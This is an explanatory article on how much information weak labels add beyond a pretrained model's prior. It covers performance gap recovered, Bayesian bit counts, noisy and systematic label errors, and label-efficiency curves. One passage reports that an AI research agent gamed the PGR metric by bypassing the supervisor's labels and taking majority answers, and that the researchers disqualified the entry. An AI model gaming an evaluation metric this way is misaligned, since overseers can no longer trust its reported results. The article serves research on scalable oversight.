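# How much information weak labels add to what a pretrained model already knows

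## What would it mean for a weak label to add information?

Weak supervision means training a machine-learning model on labels from an unreliable source. A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "correct" for a solution to a maths problem or "positive" for a film review. Researchers treat a gold label as right, usually because an expert provided it or someone checked it carefully, and gold labels tend to be expensive. A weak label comes from a cheaper source, such as a hurried annotator, a hand-written rule or a small model. Large models trained on weak labels often end up more accurate than the labels, and it is not obvious whether the labels supplied the extra accuracy or the model already had it before training on them.

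A model could already have the information in a label because of pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of building a language model. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to predict what comes next. Although nobody gives it a specific task at this stage, predicting text about chemistry or chess well takes some grasp of the subject, so the model favours some answers to a new task before it sees any labels for that task. These leanings are its pretrained prior.

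Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter stage, in which developers continue training the model on labelled examples of one task. Prompting instead leaves the parameters unchanged. In zero-shot prompting, the user describes the task and asks for an answer. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of solved examples. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a zero-shot prompt for a set of science questions. The prompt gave a question and an answer, then asked for a 1 if the answer was correct and a 0 if not.

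### The three-model experiment

The question in its present form comes from that paper, which a team at OpenAI released in December 2023. Developers steer current models by having people rate the output, and the team worried that these ratings would become unreliable once the output was too complicated for people to judge. The team had no superhuman model to test this on, so it used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

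For the language tasks, the researchers split each dataset in half and fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on gold labels from the first half. Its predictions on the second half became the weak labels, which they used to fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on gold labels to see how well it could do with proper supervision. They then scored all three models against gold labels on the same test.

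The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The tasks were 22 language benchmarks, a set of chess puzzles, and reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred). Students beat their supervisors in almost every case, which Burns and colleagues named weak-to-strong generalization. This seems strange because the training pushed the student to match the supervisor, and a perfect match would have reproduced all the supervisor's mistakes.

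To put a number on it they defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (gold-trained student − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it would have with gold labels. On the language benchmarks, the largest students often had a PGR above 50%. In chess, PGR ranged from near zero with the weakest supervisors to above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. In reward modelling it was roughly 10%. The effect also appears in models from other developers than OpenAI. EleutherAI, an open research group, trained the open model Llama 3 8B on labels from the much smaller Qwen1.5 0.5B and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets with a gap to recover.

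### What PGR leaves out

Suppose a supervisor scores 70% on a task, and a student scores 78% from a prompt, with no labels. The student scores 80% after training on the supervisor's labels, or 85% after training on gold labels instead. PGR is 10/15, or 67%, but that includes the eight points by which the student beat the supervisor before seeing any labels. The weak labels added two points, compared with seven for gold labels.

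The arithmetic is easier to see with the PGR split at the no-label score:

67% = (78 − 70)/15 + (80 − 78)/15 = 53% + 13% (with rounding)

Only the second term depends on the supervisor's labels. The first compares the supervisor with a model that has received none of them, so it would be just as large if the labels were discarded.

The label-free baseline is the accuracy that the same model reaches with no task labels, or with labels that carry no information. The marginal contribution of labels is the accuracy after training on them minus the best label-free baseline. It has to be the best one because a poor prompt lowers the baseline and makes the labels appear to add more than they do. Even the best baseline uses some human-supplied information, because someone wrote a prompt describing the task.

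PGR and the marginal contribution can come apart badly:

| Case | Supervisor | Student, no labels | Student, weak labels | Student, gold labels | PGR | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70% | 78% | 80% | 85% | 67% | 2 points |
| Same student, worse supervisor (invented) | 60% | 78% | 80% | 85% | 80% | 2 points |
| Image experiment, Burns and colleagues | 56.6% | about 0.1% (chance) | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% | about 60 points |

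In the second row, the supervisor is worse and the labels add exactly as much as in the first row, but PGR is higher. The third row uses real results except for its no-label figure. In that experiment, AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervised a vision model pretrained on images without class labels. Burns and colleagues ran no label-free baseline there, but a model that has never seen a class name cannot tell which of a thousand names fits a picture, so chance is a fair guess. PGR is lower than in the invented example, even though nearly all of the student's measured accuracy depended on having labels.

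Weak labels' contribution can also be negative. On the chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues did measure the zero-shot score, and some students with much weaker supervisors finished below it, so training on the labels had made them worse. PGR cannot show this because its formula does not include the student's zero-shot score.

Another of their results counts against reading PGR as a measure of the labels. They modified the training objective to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when those disagreed with the weak labels. For the largest students, the weight on the student's own predictions rose to 0.75 early in training, which left 0.25 for the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this change raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, even though the labels were the same and the student relied on them less.

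PGR is still the working measure. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine AI agents search for training methods that would maximise PGR. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 on a chat-preference task after a week of tuning earlier methods, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days. The team also reported results for a carefully optimised zero-shot prompt, which is the right comparison. They found the score rising for bad reasons too. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of the project, describes how one agent noticed that the most common answer to each maths problem was usually correct, so it skipped the supervisor and had the student pick that answer. The researchers disqualified the entry.

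One of the agents' legitimate methods estimates how reliable each weak label is and falls back on the student's own prior where the label looks poor. It reached a PGR of 0.78 in the small-model setting. When Wen and colleagues applied it to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, within the noise. They attributed this to the base model's preferences between replies, which were too weak as elicited to correct the labels, and suspected that a better elicitation method would have helped.

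PGR also has more ordinary problems. It breaks down when the supervisor beats the gold-trained student, as *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found no meaningful pattern in how PGR varied from one supervisor to another. The supervisor has also usually learned its task from gold labels that could have gone directly to the student, so *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a second ratio, which compares the weakly trained student with the same strong model fine-tuned on those few gold labels alone. PGR is still a reasonable measure of how close weak supervision gets to gold supervision, which is what Burns and colleagues asked, but what the labels contributed is a different question.

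### Selection or evidence

If weak labels add information, it could be of two different kinds. Explaining either kind requires the idea of a concept, meaning a rule that assigns a label to every input, such as "this solution is correct" or "this solution is long".

On the first account, concept selection, the model already has the wanted concept along with many others, and the labels indicate which one to use. The model is like someone helping a friend shelve books. The friend has put three on the left and three on the right, and the helper, who has read all the books, sees that the left side is for fiction. The helper can now shelve the remaining two hundred, and one misplaced book among the first six would probably not have caused much confusion.

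On the second account, the labels are evidence about how inputs relate to answers, and they supply facts the model lacked. For example, someone new to a region goes mushroom picking with a local, who tells them whether each find is safe to eat. The newcomer doesn't know which mushrooms are safe, so each answer gives them a new fact. They need a great many answers to learn the local species, and when the local is wrong, they learn something false.

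Burns and colleagues leaned towards selection from the start. They argued that a model able to write complicated code should already have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked, so the supervisor need only draw that out. They explained the student's success by salience, which is how readily a model adopts a concept when several would fit the task. EleutherAI put the same idea in terms of probability. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed way of labelling than for the truth, since that way of labelling fits them exactly. The student can still end up nearer the truth if its prior favours the truth strongly enough.

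There is good evidence that the prior is necessary for a model to outperform its weak supervisor. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 154 snapshots of one language model and 317 of another from successive points in pretraining, and trained each on weak labels from a smaller model. The earliest snapshots, roughly the first 15 of the 154, did not outperform the smaller model. Later ones did, and then the improvement levelled off. This does not establish that the labels work by selection, because a better pretrained model would presumably also make better use of new facts.

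The two accounts can also both apply to the same case. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a small mathematical model of a student. Pretraining has narrowed the feature the student needs to a limited family of directions in its input space, and training on the weak labels identifies the right one. The number of training examples required grows as the 3/2 power of the family's dimension and does not depend on the size of the whole input space. Awano and Suzuki reasonably call this elicitation, but the labels also supply a direction that the student did not have.

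A large marginal contribution is consistent with both accounts. Labels might add 30 points by teaching the model something, or by pointing it to a concept that the prompt did not bring out. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a hidden ability and a model without that ability can get the same zero-shot score, and that accuracy can rise with more data in either case.

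### Bits and codelength

Accuracy is a crude measure of information, and some of the research uses bits instead. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose somebody wants to use a model's predictions to record a list of labels as compactly as possible. The efficient scheme gives short codes to labels the model rates as likely and long codes to labels it rates as unlikely. A label's codelength is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to that label. The codelength is one bit at p = 0.5, about 0.15 bits at 0.9, and about 3.3 bits at 0.1. As Donoway and colleagues explain, this is the same quantity as the cross-entropy loss that fine-tuning reduces. A label that the model already rated as very likely therefore adds almost nothing, but a label it rated as unlikely doesn't necessarily add a lot. Labels from a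 fair coin take a full bit each, however many the model trains on, and contain nothing for it to learn. A wrong weak label can take 3.3 bits simply because the student was confident in the right answer.

### Why it matters for supervision

Burns and colleagues had in mind cases like judging whether a million lines of code are safe to run when no reviewer can follow them. If labels work as evidence, the prospects are poor, because the model needs facts about which programs are safe and people cannot supply them. The prospects are much better if labels mainly select a concept the model already has. A few careful labels on programs small enough to check might then be enough to indicate the concept "safe", and the model's own knowledge would cover the rest. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives some support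 to the idea that pretraining supplies most of what a task needs. It reports that adapting a pretrained model to a task often takes only a few kilobytes of information.

Selection can pick the wrong concept without anyone noticing. "This code is safe" and "a human reviewer would approve this code" give the same label on every program that the reviewer judges correctly. A model that selected the second concept would pass every test built from such programs, and the two concepts would give different labels only on programs that nobody can check.

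Something similar already happens on tasks that people can check. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) used a dataset of political statements to test methods that don't rely on reliable labels for the target cases. When prompted to judge whether each statement was factually correct, all but one of the methods gave outputs that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. The researchers could tell because they had gold labels for both. EleutherAI concludes that even when a model happens to generalise as intended, somebody has to verify it with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

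## How many labels does it take to pick out one concept?

Bayes' rule gives an exact form to EleutherAI's explanation of weak-to-strong generalization, in which the labels favour the supervisor's way of labelling and the prior favours the truth. For two rival concepts A and B, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the learner's odds on A against B before a label arrives. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that label if A is right, divided by its probability if B is right. Multiplying the two gives the new odds. Taking base-2 logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, with the results measured in bits. If the learner starts at odds of 8 to 1 on A, then A leads by 3 bits. If the next label is four times as probable under B, the lead drops by 2 bits and the odds on A are 2 to 1.

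Suppose the labels contain no errors, so each one rules out every concept that disagrees with it. To identify a concept with prior probability p, the labels have to rule out all the others, which reduces the total prior probability of the remaining concepts from 1 to p. Each halving takes one bit, so identifying the concept takes log₂(1/p) bits. Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely concepts takes 10 bits. If pretraining has given a concept a prior probability of 1/4, identifying it takes 2 bits, however complicated it is. If a model has already sorted the inputs into two groups and only has to learn which name goes with which group, it needs 1 bit.

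### Labels without errors

Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994) worked out how a learner's mistakes depend on this quantity in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning*. They define the information in a label as −log₂ of the share of the remaining probability held by concepts that agree with the label. This is the label's codelength under the learner's own prediction. Donoway and colleagues' measurements on real models also start from codelengths, summed over a training run. A yes-or-no label carries at most 1 bit on average, so 10 bits require at least 10 labels. Ten are enough only if each one halves the remaining probability. If concepts holding 99% of the remaining probability already agree on a label, it carries 0.08 bits on average.

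The bound on mistakes has a short proof. The learner predicts whichever answer has more of the remaining probability behind it, so each mistake eliminates at least half of that probability. The total never falls below p, the prior probability of the correct concept, so the learner makes at most log₂(1/p) mistakes however many examples it sees. That is 10 mistakes for the one concept in 1,024 and 2 for the concept with a prior of 1/4. If the prior is accurate, the expected number of mistakes is at most half the expected information, or 5 in the first case.

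A learner with an inaccurate prior needs more information to find the right concept. Suppose a concept is correct on half of all tasks, but the learner's prior gives it a probability of 1/1,024. A learner with an accurate prior would need 1 bit to find it, while this one needs 10. Haussler and colleagues prove that, in general, the excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They also prove that, with an accurate prior and inputs that arrive at random, the expected information per label never rises as training goes on.

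A guarantee for randomly drawn inputs takes more labels than the information count suggests. The standard one is the Occam bound, which Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, set out for a finite list of N concepts. The learner takes

m = (1/ε) ln(N/δ)

examples and picks any concept that fits them all. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate is then no more than ε. The proof works by elimination. A concept with an error rate above ε fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is less than δ/N. There are fewer than N such concepts, so the chance that any of them survives is below δ.

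For 1,024 concepts, a tolerated error rate of 10% and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is 100 labels, ten times the information-theoretic minimum. Most of the difference comes from allowing for concepts that nearly agree with the right one. If two concepts differ on one input in ten, nine labels in ten don't help tell them apart.

A good prior lowers this number too. Suppose the right concept has prior probability p, and the learner picks the most probable concept that fits the labels. Only concepts with a prior of at least p can displace the right one, and there are at most 1/p of them. So 1/p replaces N in the bound, which drops from 100 labels to 44 when p = 1/4. *Occam's Razor*, a textbook chapter on learning theory, covers the version that gives the bound its name, in which the learner favours concepts with short descriptions. For a pretrained model, the relevant description length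 is log₂(1/p), so a concept that takes pages to explain in English can still have a short description.

### Labels with random errors

Weak labels are wrong some of the time. In the simplest case the supervisor flips each label independently with probability e. Consider a learner at even odds between two concepts, and a label with a 20% error rate on an input where they disagree. The label moves the learner to 80:20. The uncertainty that remains is

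H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

which is 0.72 bits at e = 0.2. The learner started with 1 bit of uncertainty, so it gained 0.28. In general a noisy yes-or-no label carries at most 1 − H(e) bits.

Gentile and Helmbold (1998) show in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples* that any learning method needs at least as many labels as the number of bits needed to identify the concept divided by the number of bits of information in one noisy label.

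| Error rate | Bits per label, at most | Labels for 10 bits, at least | Labels for 2 bits, at least | 1/(1 − 2e)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 36 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 0.03 | about 345 | 69 | 25 |
| 49% | 0.0003 | about 34,700 | about 6,900 | 2,500 |

Raising the label error rate from 20% to 40% multiplies the number of labels needed by almost ten. A learner that is allowed to fail occasionally needs slightly fewer labels. With a 5% chance of failure, Gentile and Helmbold's formula gives about 8.5 bits for the 1,024 concepts instead of 10, or 31 labels at 20% error.

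A learner that chooses its own questions can come close to these minimums. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, study a search for an item's place in a sorted list of n items, where each comparison comes back wrong with probability e. For long lists, they prove that the best possible method needs about this many comparisons on average:

(1 − δ) log₂(n)/(1 − H(e)) + 2 log₂(1/δ)/((1 − 2e) log₂((1 − e)/e))

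The first term is essentially the minimum from the table, and the second is the number of extra comparisons needed to be confident that the answer is right. With 1,024 items and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 47 comparisons at 20% error and about 454 at 40%, though it becomes exact only as the list grows. People don't pick fine-tuning examples this carefully, so a model will usually need more.

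Learning theorists more often estimate that random errors multiply the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2e)², the factor in the last column of the table. This factor is 2.8 at 20% error and 25 at 40%, whereas the information count gives 3.6 and 34. Angluin and Laird's analysis explains the square. When labels are noisy, there may be no concept that fits them all, so their learner picks the concept that disagrees with the fewest. The right concept disagrees with a share e of the labels, and a concept with a true error rate of ε disagrees with a share e + ε(1 − 2e). Random errors therefore shrink the gap between the two from ε to ε(1 − 2e), and the sample needed to detect a gap between two frequencies grows as one over the square of the gap.

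Their guarantee requires 2 ln(2N/δ)/(ε²(1 − 2e)²) labels, which is more than necessary. For the 1,024 concepts, with the same tolerances as before, that is about 5,900 labels at 20% error. They note that Laird had already calculated a better bound in 1987, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

The two multipliers differ because they assume clean labels that carry different amounts of information. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) surveys results on how much information survives random corruption. Labels flipped at rate e keep at most (1 − 2e)² of the clean label's information, or 36% at 20% error. That limit applies to clean labels that carry very little information, such as one that comes out "yes" 51% of the time under one hypothesis and 49% under the other. The maximum share falls as the clean label carries more information,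 and for a label that carries a full bit it is 1 − H(e), or 28%. Multiplying the 10 clean labels by 2.8 would therefore give too few noisy labels (28), because each of those 10 had to carry a full bit.

Pretrained models often already predict the label with confidence, so a weak label adds less information than in either previous case. Suppose the model is 99% sure of an answer. A clean label then adds 0.08 bits on average, and a label with a 20% error rate adds 0.012 bits, about 15% as much. If the noisy label contradicts the model, the probability that the model is wrong rises from 1% to about 4%, so the label is still more likely to be wrong.

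### Selection and evidence on the same scale

None of this arithmetic separates concept selection from evidence. Both are Bayesian updating, and they differ in how many bits the prior leaves open.

The newcomer learning about mushrooms from a local has no idea which of the 200 local species are safe, so there are 200 separate yes-or-no facts, or 200 bits, to learn. If 20% of the labels are wrong, this takes at least 720 labels, whereas picking out a concept with a prior of 1/4 takes at least 8. For the newcomer, a clean label on a new species provides a full bit, even for the last species. When there are only 10 bits to learn, all the labels together provide at most 10 bits, and late in training the learner can predict nearly every clean label before it arrives.

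Suppose a model has 1,000 features and the right answer depends on some weighted sum of them. There are infinitely many such rules, so log₂ N is no use. Haussler and colleagues instead use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For weighted sums of 1,000 features, it is 1,001. They show that a Bayesian learner's chance of a mistake on the m-th random example is at most this dimension divided by m, even if its prior is accurate but gives little information. After 10,000 clean labels, the bound is about 10%. With a prior concentrated on a few of those rules, the learner would need only a tiny fraction of the labels to reach 10%.

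On this view, whether a model "already has" a concept is a matter of degree. A concept with a prior of 1/4 surely counts. With a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, selecting the concept would take at least 1,000 clean labels, and it seems more natural to call that teaching. No number of labels can select a concept whose prior is exactly zero, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero.

These counts are what an ideal Bayesian learner would need. Fine-tuning is not exact Bayesian updating, and we can't simply read a network's prior off its parameters, so the measured number of weak labels needed to replace one gold label can differ considerably from what these counts imply.

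### Errors that follow a pattern

So far the errors have been random, and more labels have always helped. More labels may not help if the supervisor's errors follow a rule that the student could learn.

Suppose the supervisor labels inputs using its own concept, which agrees with the true concept on 80% of them. The labels are then 80% accurate, as in the random case at 20% error. The student has both concepts and assumes that 20% of the labels are wrong at random. On the 80% of inputs where the concepts agree, the label doesn't change the odds between them. On the other 20%, the label matches the supervisor's concept. The student assigns that label a probability of 0.8 under the supervisor's concept and 0.2 under the true one, so the odds shift towards the wrong concept by a factor of 4, or 2 bits. Averaged over all inputs, each label favours the wrong concept by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 bits.

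If pretraining favors the truth by 20 bits, or odds of about a million to one, about 50 labels cancel that advantage. After 100 labels, the odds are about a million to one against the truth.

More weak labels can therefore make a student worse. Suppose the truth is one of 1,024 equally likely concepts, and the supervisor's concept has prior log-odds of 20 bits against it relative to the truth. If the supervisor's errors look random relative to the other 1,023 concepts, the student needs at least 36 labels to single out the truth, and after about 50 the supervisor's concept becomes more probable than the truth. The student does best if training stops between those two points, after which its accuracy falls towards 80%. At 40% systematic error, with a student that assumes 40% random error, there is no good place to stop, because the supervisor's concept becomes more probable than the truth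 after about 85 labels, while singling out the truth would take at least 345.

How quickly the student loses its 20-bit advantage depends on how much random label error it assumes. If the supervisor is wrong on 20% of inputs, a student that assumes 5% error loses the advantage after about 24 labels. A student that assumes 40% error keeps it for about 171 labels, but learns much more slowly from correct labels.

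When errors are systematic, estimating the error rate e from the labels makes things worse. Angluin and Laird show that the smallest disagreement rate of any concept on the list is a good estimate of e for random errors. But with systematic errors, the supervisor's own concept matches every label, so the estimate is zero and the student treats the labels as perfect.

Suppose that in one world concept A is true but the supervisor labels by B, and that in another B is true and the supervisor never errs. The labels are identical in both worlds, so they give the student no information about which one it is in, and a cleverer statistical method would not help. Gentile and Helmbold describe the worst adversarial noise in the same terms, noting that no number of labels is enough if an adversary can make them statistically independent of the right concept. To tell the two worlds apart, the student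 has to rely on its prior or on gold labels for inputs where A and B differ.

Errors can also mislead without being fully systematic. In an example from Angluin and Laird, there are two kinds of input, one making up 90% of cases and the other 10%, and the right answer is always "yes". The supervisor is wrong on 48% of the common kind and 60% of the rare kind, or 49.2% overall. The rule "yes for the common kind, no for the rare kind" disagrees with only 47.2% of the labels, so it fits them better than the correct rule does, even though the average error rate is below one half. A larger sample would make the learner more likely to choose it. The correct rule fits best in the long run if the supervisor is right more often than not on every kind of input, even when some kinds are much noisier than others.

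Learning theory makes a similar distinction between random errors and errors chosen to mislead. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that many efficient algorithms have versions that reach any desired accuracy despite random errors, as long as the error rate is below one half. In the adversarial models they study, the error rate limits how accurate a learner can be. In one of them, malicious noise, an adversary can replace a random share of the examples with arbitrary ones. Nasty noise is harsher because the adversary sees the whole dataset before choosing which examples to corrupt.

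*Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* cites the standard result that no sample size can guarantee an error rate of ε when the malicious noise rate is ε/(1 + ε) or more. At 20% malicious noise, for example, no amount of data can guarantee an error rate of 25%. But a learner with unlimited computing time can still reduce its error to a constant multiple of the noise rate, as Blanc and colleagues note. These results describe the worst case, where an adversary chooses the errors, rather than the mistakes of a small model or a tired annotator.

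### Learning from labels that look like guesses

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove that a student trained on labels barely better than coin flips can approach perfect accuracy, even though it can reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly.

Wu and Sahai's supervisor and student are linear models, which compute a weighted sum of an input's features and answer according to its sign. The features follow a normal distribution, and the true label is the sign of one particular feature. The model represents pretraining by how much each feature varies. A few features, including the one that determines the label, vary much more than the rest, and this contrast is stronger for the student. The supervisor's features are a subset of the student's, up to scaling, so the student could copy the supervisor. Wu and Sahai insist on this to rule out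 independent errors, because a student that cannot represent the supervisor's errors has a much easier task.

The supervisor trains on n gold labels, then labels a larger set of m inputs for the student. Both models have more features than training examples. Each learns the smallest weights that fit all its training labels exactly, so the student also fits the supervisor's wrong labels. Fitting these errors can be nearly harmless here, an effect called "benign overfitting". The weights that absorb the errors spread over a huge number of low-variance features, and their effects mostly cancel on a new input.

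The student's score on a new input then behaves like λ times the true feature plus standard normal noise, where λ measures how much of the true signal survived training relative to the contamination. Its accuracy is

1/2 + arctan(λ)/π

which is 50% at λ = 0, 75% at λ = 1 and 97% at λ = 10. The theorem says when λ grows and when it vanishes. As n increases, there are settings in which the supervisor's accuracy tends to 50% while the student's tends to 100%, provided that m grows faster than a certain power of n. If m grows more slowly than that, the student ends up guessing too.

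The theorem concerns the limit and ignores constant factors, but a finite example can illustrate it. Suppose the supervisor is trained on n = 1,000 gold labels and has about 32,000 features, with a variance ratio of only 4. The student has a million features, about eight of which have 22 times the variance of the others. These values satisfy the theorem's conditions, and the student's threshold is roughly 16,000 weak labels or about 2,000 gold labels. The 1,000 gold labels that trained the supervisor would therefore not have been enough for the student either.

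This is fairly close to selection, because the student's features already favour eight directions out of a million and the weak labels pick out the right one. However, principal component analysis, a standard method for finding high-variance directions in unlabelled data, cannot recover the eight favoured directions from the examples available.

The assumptions are strong, since real features are not normally distributed and the truth rarely lines up with a single high-variance direction. Wu and Sahai argue that this alignment is essentially necessary for the jump from guessing to perfect accuracy, and that without it accuracy would move between two intermediate levels. In their simulations with n = 50, the supervisor's accuracy was close to chance and the student improved gradually as the number of weak labels grew.

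The theorem holds only up to a certain number of weak labels. Wu and Sahai imposed this limit for technical reasons but believe it is essentially tight. They expect, but have not proved, that a student trained by gradient descent will start to imitate its supervisor once the weak labels far outnumber the features. They think imitation could also start earlier if the supervisor's mistakes lie along a direction in which the student's features have intermediate variance. In Bayesian terms, the truth would then have a smaller advantage in the prior.

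## How does accuracy change as labels are added?

What a model already knows from pretraining affects how quickly it learns a task. To measure this, researchers train the model on 10 labels, then 20, then 40, and plot its test accuracy against the number of labels. Small choices in how they build this label-efficiency curve can substantially change how quickly the model appears to learn.

### Building the curve

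The training sets should be nested, with the 20-label set containing the 10-label set plus ten more. Otherwise, a jump in accuracy between two sizes might only be due to better examples in the second draw. The sizes usually grow by a roughly constant factor, because accuracy tends to rise quickly at first and slowly later. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, used 10, 15, 20, 32, 50 and so on up to the full dataset.

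Each point also needs several runs with different random seeds. Le Scao and Rush did four runs per point, or 1,892 in all. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (2024) found that small fine-tuned models needed about 100 labels on average to match large general models that received only a prompt or a few examples. Allowing for variation between runs raised that number by 100% to 200% on average, and by far more in the worst cases.

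The best way to plot accuracy against the number of labels is to show the mean and spread of the runs. Le Scao and Rush instead plotted, for each number of labels, the best result achieved with that many or fewer, so their curves can never fall.

Researchers set aside some labelled examples, called validation labels, to decide when to stop training and which settings to use. These are easy to leave out of the label count, and if they are left out, their contribution to accuracy is wrongly attributed to the weak labels. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested five methods of learning from weak labels on eight language datasets. All five produced models more accurate than the weak labels when gold validation labels guided the choice of settings, but without them the methods barely beat the weak labels or fell short of them. On most datasets, training directly on the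 gold labels worked better once there were more than about 10 per class.

The accuracy curve should start at zero labels, with the label-free baseline, and appear beside a gold-label curve for the same model. In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) plotted both curves to find the crossover point, where training on gold labels alone catches up with a method that also uses weak labels. On four of six older datasets, this took fewer than 200 gold labels. Harder tasks required more. The crossover came after more than 1,000 gold labels on bank queries with 77 possible labels and on product reviews with 31. On a dataset of unfair contract terms, training on gold labels alone did not catch up even with all 200 available labels.

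### Reading the shape

Most features of a curve have a tempting interpretation and at least one other possible cause.

| Part of the curve | Tempting reading | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| High score at zero labels | Pretraining supplied the ability | The test questions were in the pretraining data |
| Low score at zero labels | The model lacks the ability | The prompt failed to bring it out |
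| Steep early rise | The labels select a concept the model already has | The rule is easy to learn, or the first labels teach the answer format |
| Plateau below the gold curve | The student has learned its supervisor's errors | Random errors have slowed learning, and the curve is still creeping up |
| Later decline | The student is starting to imitate its supervisor | Training went on too long, or a few runs were unlucky |

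The rise in accuracy is the hardest part to interpret, because it can look the same whether training brings out an ability the model already has (elicitation) or creates one it lacks (teaching). With elicitation, accuracy may well jump in a single run when the model settles on the right concept, but if runs jump at different numbers of labels, their average is a smooth slope. Teaching can produce the same slope as the model picks up one fact after another. Individual runs are therefore worth examining, although a jump wouldn't prove elicitation, since a model can also learn a new rule abruptly.

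The training method alone doesn't show whether a model is learning a new capability or revealing one it already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that fine-tuning on demonstrations can do either, because good enough demonstrations may contain behaviour the model would never have produced by itself. Donoway and colleagues look for the difference by measuring information in bits instead of accuracy. In their toy models of elicitation, each further example adds less generalisable information than the last, whereas in teaching the amount per example can rise for a while.

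### What a prior is worth in labels

On a plot of accuracy against number of labels, the horizontal distance between a pretrained model's curve and the curve for the same network with random starting parameters shows how many labels the pretrained model's prior replaces. Suppose the pretrained model reaches 80% accuracy with 50 labels and the randomly initialized network needs 5,000. At that accuracy, the prior replaces 4,950 labels, and the pretrained model needs one-hundredth as many. Both figures could be quite different at 85%. If the randomly initialized network never reaches 90%, no number of labels is equivalent to the prior at that accuracy.

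The two networks should have the same architecture, or the comparison will mix the effects of pretraining and architecture. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026) pairs each pretrained model of brain recordings with a randomly initialised copy at six data budgets. It reports the vertical gap, the difference in score at a given budget. This gap is easier to measure but doesn't convert into a number of labels.

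Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, introduced a version of the horizontal measure for language models. They pretrained models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and estimated how much more Python an untrained model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss. They called this quantity the effective data transferred. For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, it was roughly 1,000 times the Python the model had actually trained on. Across many sizes, they fitted the formula

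D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

where D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F the fine-tuning data, both in characters, and N is the number of parameters. The formula gives a multiplier of about 475 for the same example, so it is a rough guide. With ten times as much fine-tuning data, the prior's worth in characters rises by only about half, and the multiplier D_T/D_F falls by a factor of 6.6.

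The formula holds only when fine-tuning data is scarce. When fine-tuned on plenty of Python, the smallest pretrained models did worse than models that had not been pretrained. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that pretraining had left the smallest models' parameters in a state that made it hard for them to adapt, but they did not check whether better training settings would have fixed this. They were also unsure whether the formula would apply to labelled tasks, since their models only predicted text. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds the amount of pretraining to the formula, which allows an estimate of the most that unlimited pretraining could contribute to a task.

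Le Scao and Rush measured the worth of a prompt in the same way. They fine-tuned two versions of the pretrained model RoBERTa-large, one whose new output layer started with random parameters and one that answered a question by filling in a blank with a word such as "yes" or "no". They plotted each version's accuracy against the number of labels, then divided the area between the two curves by the range of accuracies that both covered. The prompt was worth about 3,500 labels on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and about 750 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it was worth minus 424 labels.

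Both versions had the same pretraining, and a prompt contains no labelled examples. A short description of the task could therefore replace the extra labels, which looks like concept selection. In a control experiment, Le Scao and Rush replaced the answer words with random first names, so that the model had to learn what each name stood for. The prompt kept about 3,350 labels of its 3,500-label advantage on MNLI, but only 12 of 90 on CB, a dataset of 250 examples. The meaning of the answer words mattered a great deal when labels were scarce and very little on MNLI. The rest of the advantage came from the wording of the question and perhaps from reusing the pretrained output layer, so some of the replaced labels may have been training a new layer rather than selecting a concept.

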